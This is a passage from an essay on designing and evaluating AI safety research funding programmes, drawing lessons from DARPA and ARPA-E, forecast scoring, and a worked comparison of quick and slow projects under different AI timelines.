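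An agency that leaves evaluation until later may be unable to tell how many of its programmes succeeded. GAO could not reliably determine how many of the 150 programmes that DARPA completed between 2010 and 2014 had led to technology in use, because DARPA had defined and tracked success inconsistently.

ARPA-E had better records but still ended up arguing about which companies to count. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* reports that a spokesperson objected to a study of how the agency's startups had performed because it left out companies that grew out of university research. Both sides could have settled this before anyone knew the results.

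An AI safety programme should therefore define in writing what counts as a good result, as replication and as adoption before it invites applications. It should also keep every reviewer's score, ask all applicants for permission to contact them later, and set aside money to follow those it rejects. ARPA-E kept its data on 2,335 full applications, so the National Academies' consultants could work out which projects would have won on scores alone. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) grew out of the same work.

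When several proposals are almost tied, the funder could choose between them by lottery, which would make it fairer to compare winners with near-misses. Few AI safety programmes will make enough grants to learn much from this on their own, so funders would have to collect the same data and pool it. The main drawbacks are record-keeping, some loss of privacy for applicants, and embarrassment if rejected teams did just as well.

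### Would honest forecasts lose the money?

An applicant who forecasts a 9 percent chance of adoption may well lose to one who promises 70 percent. Accurate forecasts might also deter funders from starting worthwhile programmes, since Hirschman's "hiding hand" principle holds that people often take on such projects only because they underestimate the difficulties.

A programme should also report its expected cost per success. Suppose the three stages of the imagined project cost £5 million, £3 million and £2 million, and the funder pays for each stage only if the previous one succeeds. The expected cost is 5 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.35 × 2 = £7.8 million. With a 21 percent chance of eventual adoption, that is about £37 million per adopted tool. A funder might think this cheap for a tool that catches dangerous faults in leading models, even though a 9 percent chance of adoption by year five sounds hopeless.

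Funders can also reward accuracy by scoring forecasts. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting adoption as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is 9 percent, an applicant who says so should expect a score of about 0.08, and one who says 70 percent should expect about 0.45. But the funder would need many forecasts, and several years, to tell honest applicants from lucky ones.

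ARPA-E's history is mildly encouraging for programmes that are open about risk. Congress created it to take risks that industry would not, and has kept funding it. AAU (2026), an association of American research universities that lobbies for the agency, puts its total funding at $4.21 billion for more than 1,700 projects. But openness about risk did not make that funding secure. The National Academies found that every year ARPA-E faced the threat of losing its whole budget. It protected its projects by setting aside their full funding at the start, but it could not plan decades ahead as DARPA does.

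### Can anyone afford to be patient?

The opposite objection is that a nine-year schedule is useless if powerful AI arrives in three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to treat the recent shift towards shorter timelines as a real signal. It also warns that many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines prove right. In Gan's more formal account of the trade-off, safety research done later may be more productive, but waiting leaves earlier models unprotected.

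Many funders would respond by paying for both quick and slow work. To show how much this helps, the table compares the expected value of the slow project in the worked schedule with that of a quick project that costs the same and has a 40 percent chance of adoption within two years. An adopted quick method counts as 1, and a slow method that developers adopt in time counts as 5. These figures are invented too.

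| How the funder spends the money | Dangerous capability arrives just after year 3 | Dangerous capability arrives just after year 9 |
|---|---|---|
| All on quick projects | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All on slow projects | 0.04 | 1.05 |
| Half on each | 0.22 | 0.73 |

The mixture avoids the worst result in both cases but never gives the best. If only these two dates were possible, a funder who cared only about the average result would put everything into quick work when the early date was more than about 64 percent likely, and everything into slow work otherwise. The case for mixing depends on two considerations the table leaves out. The tenth quick project is probably less useful than the first, and a funder may reasonably want to avoid having nothing ready.

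A mixed portfolio also only partly answers the worry about candour. Quick projects give the programme results to show impatient funders, but they may make the slow ones look like failures by comparison, so the programme would have to protect funding for slow projects from the start. Quick, measurable work is also what AI companies are most likely to do anyway, as ARIA found with its machine learning strand. A public funder may therefore want to spend more on slow work than its own forecasts of AI progress would suggest, and accept that some of it will come too late.
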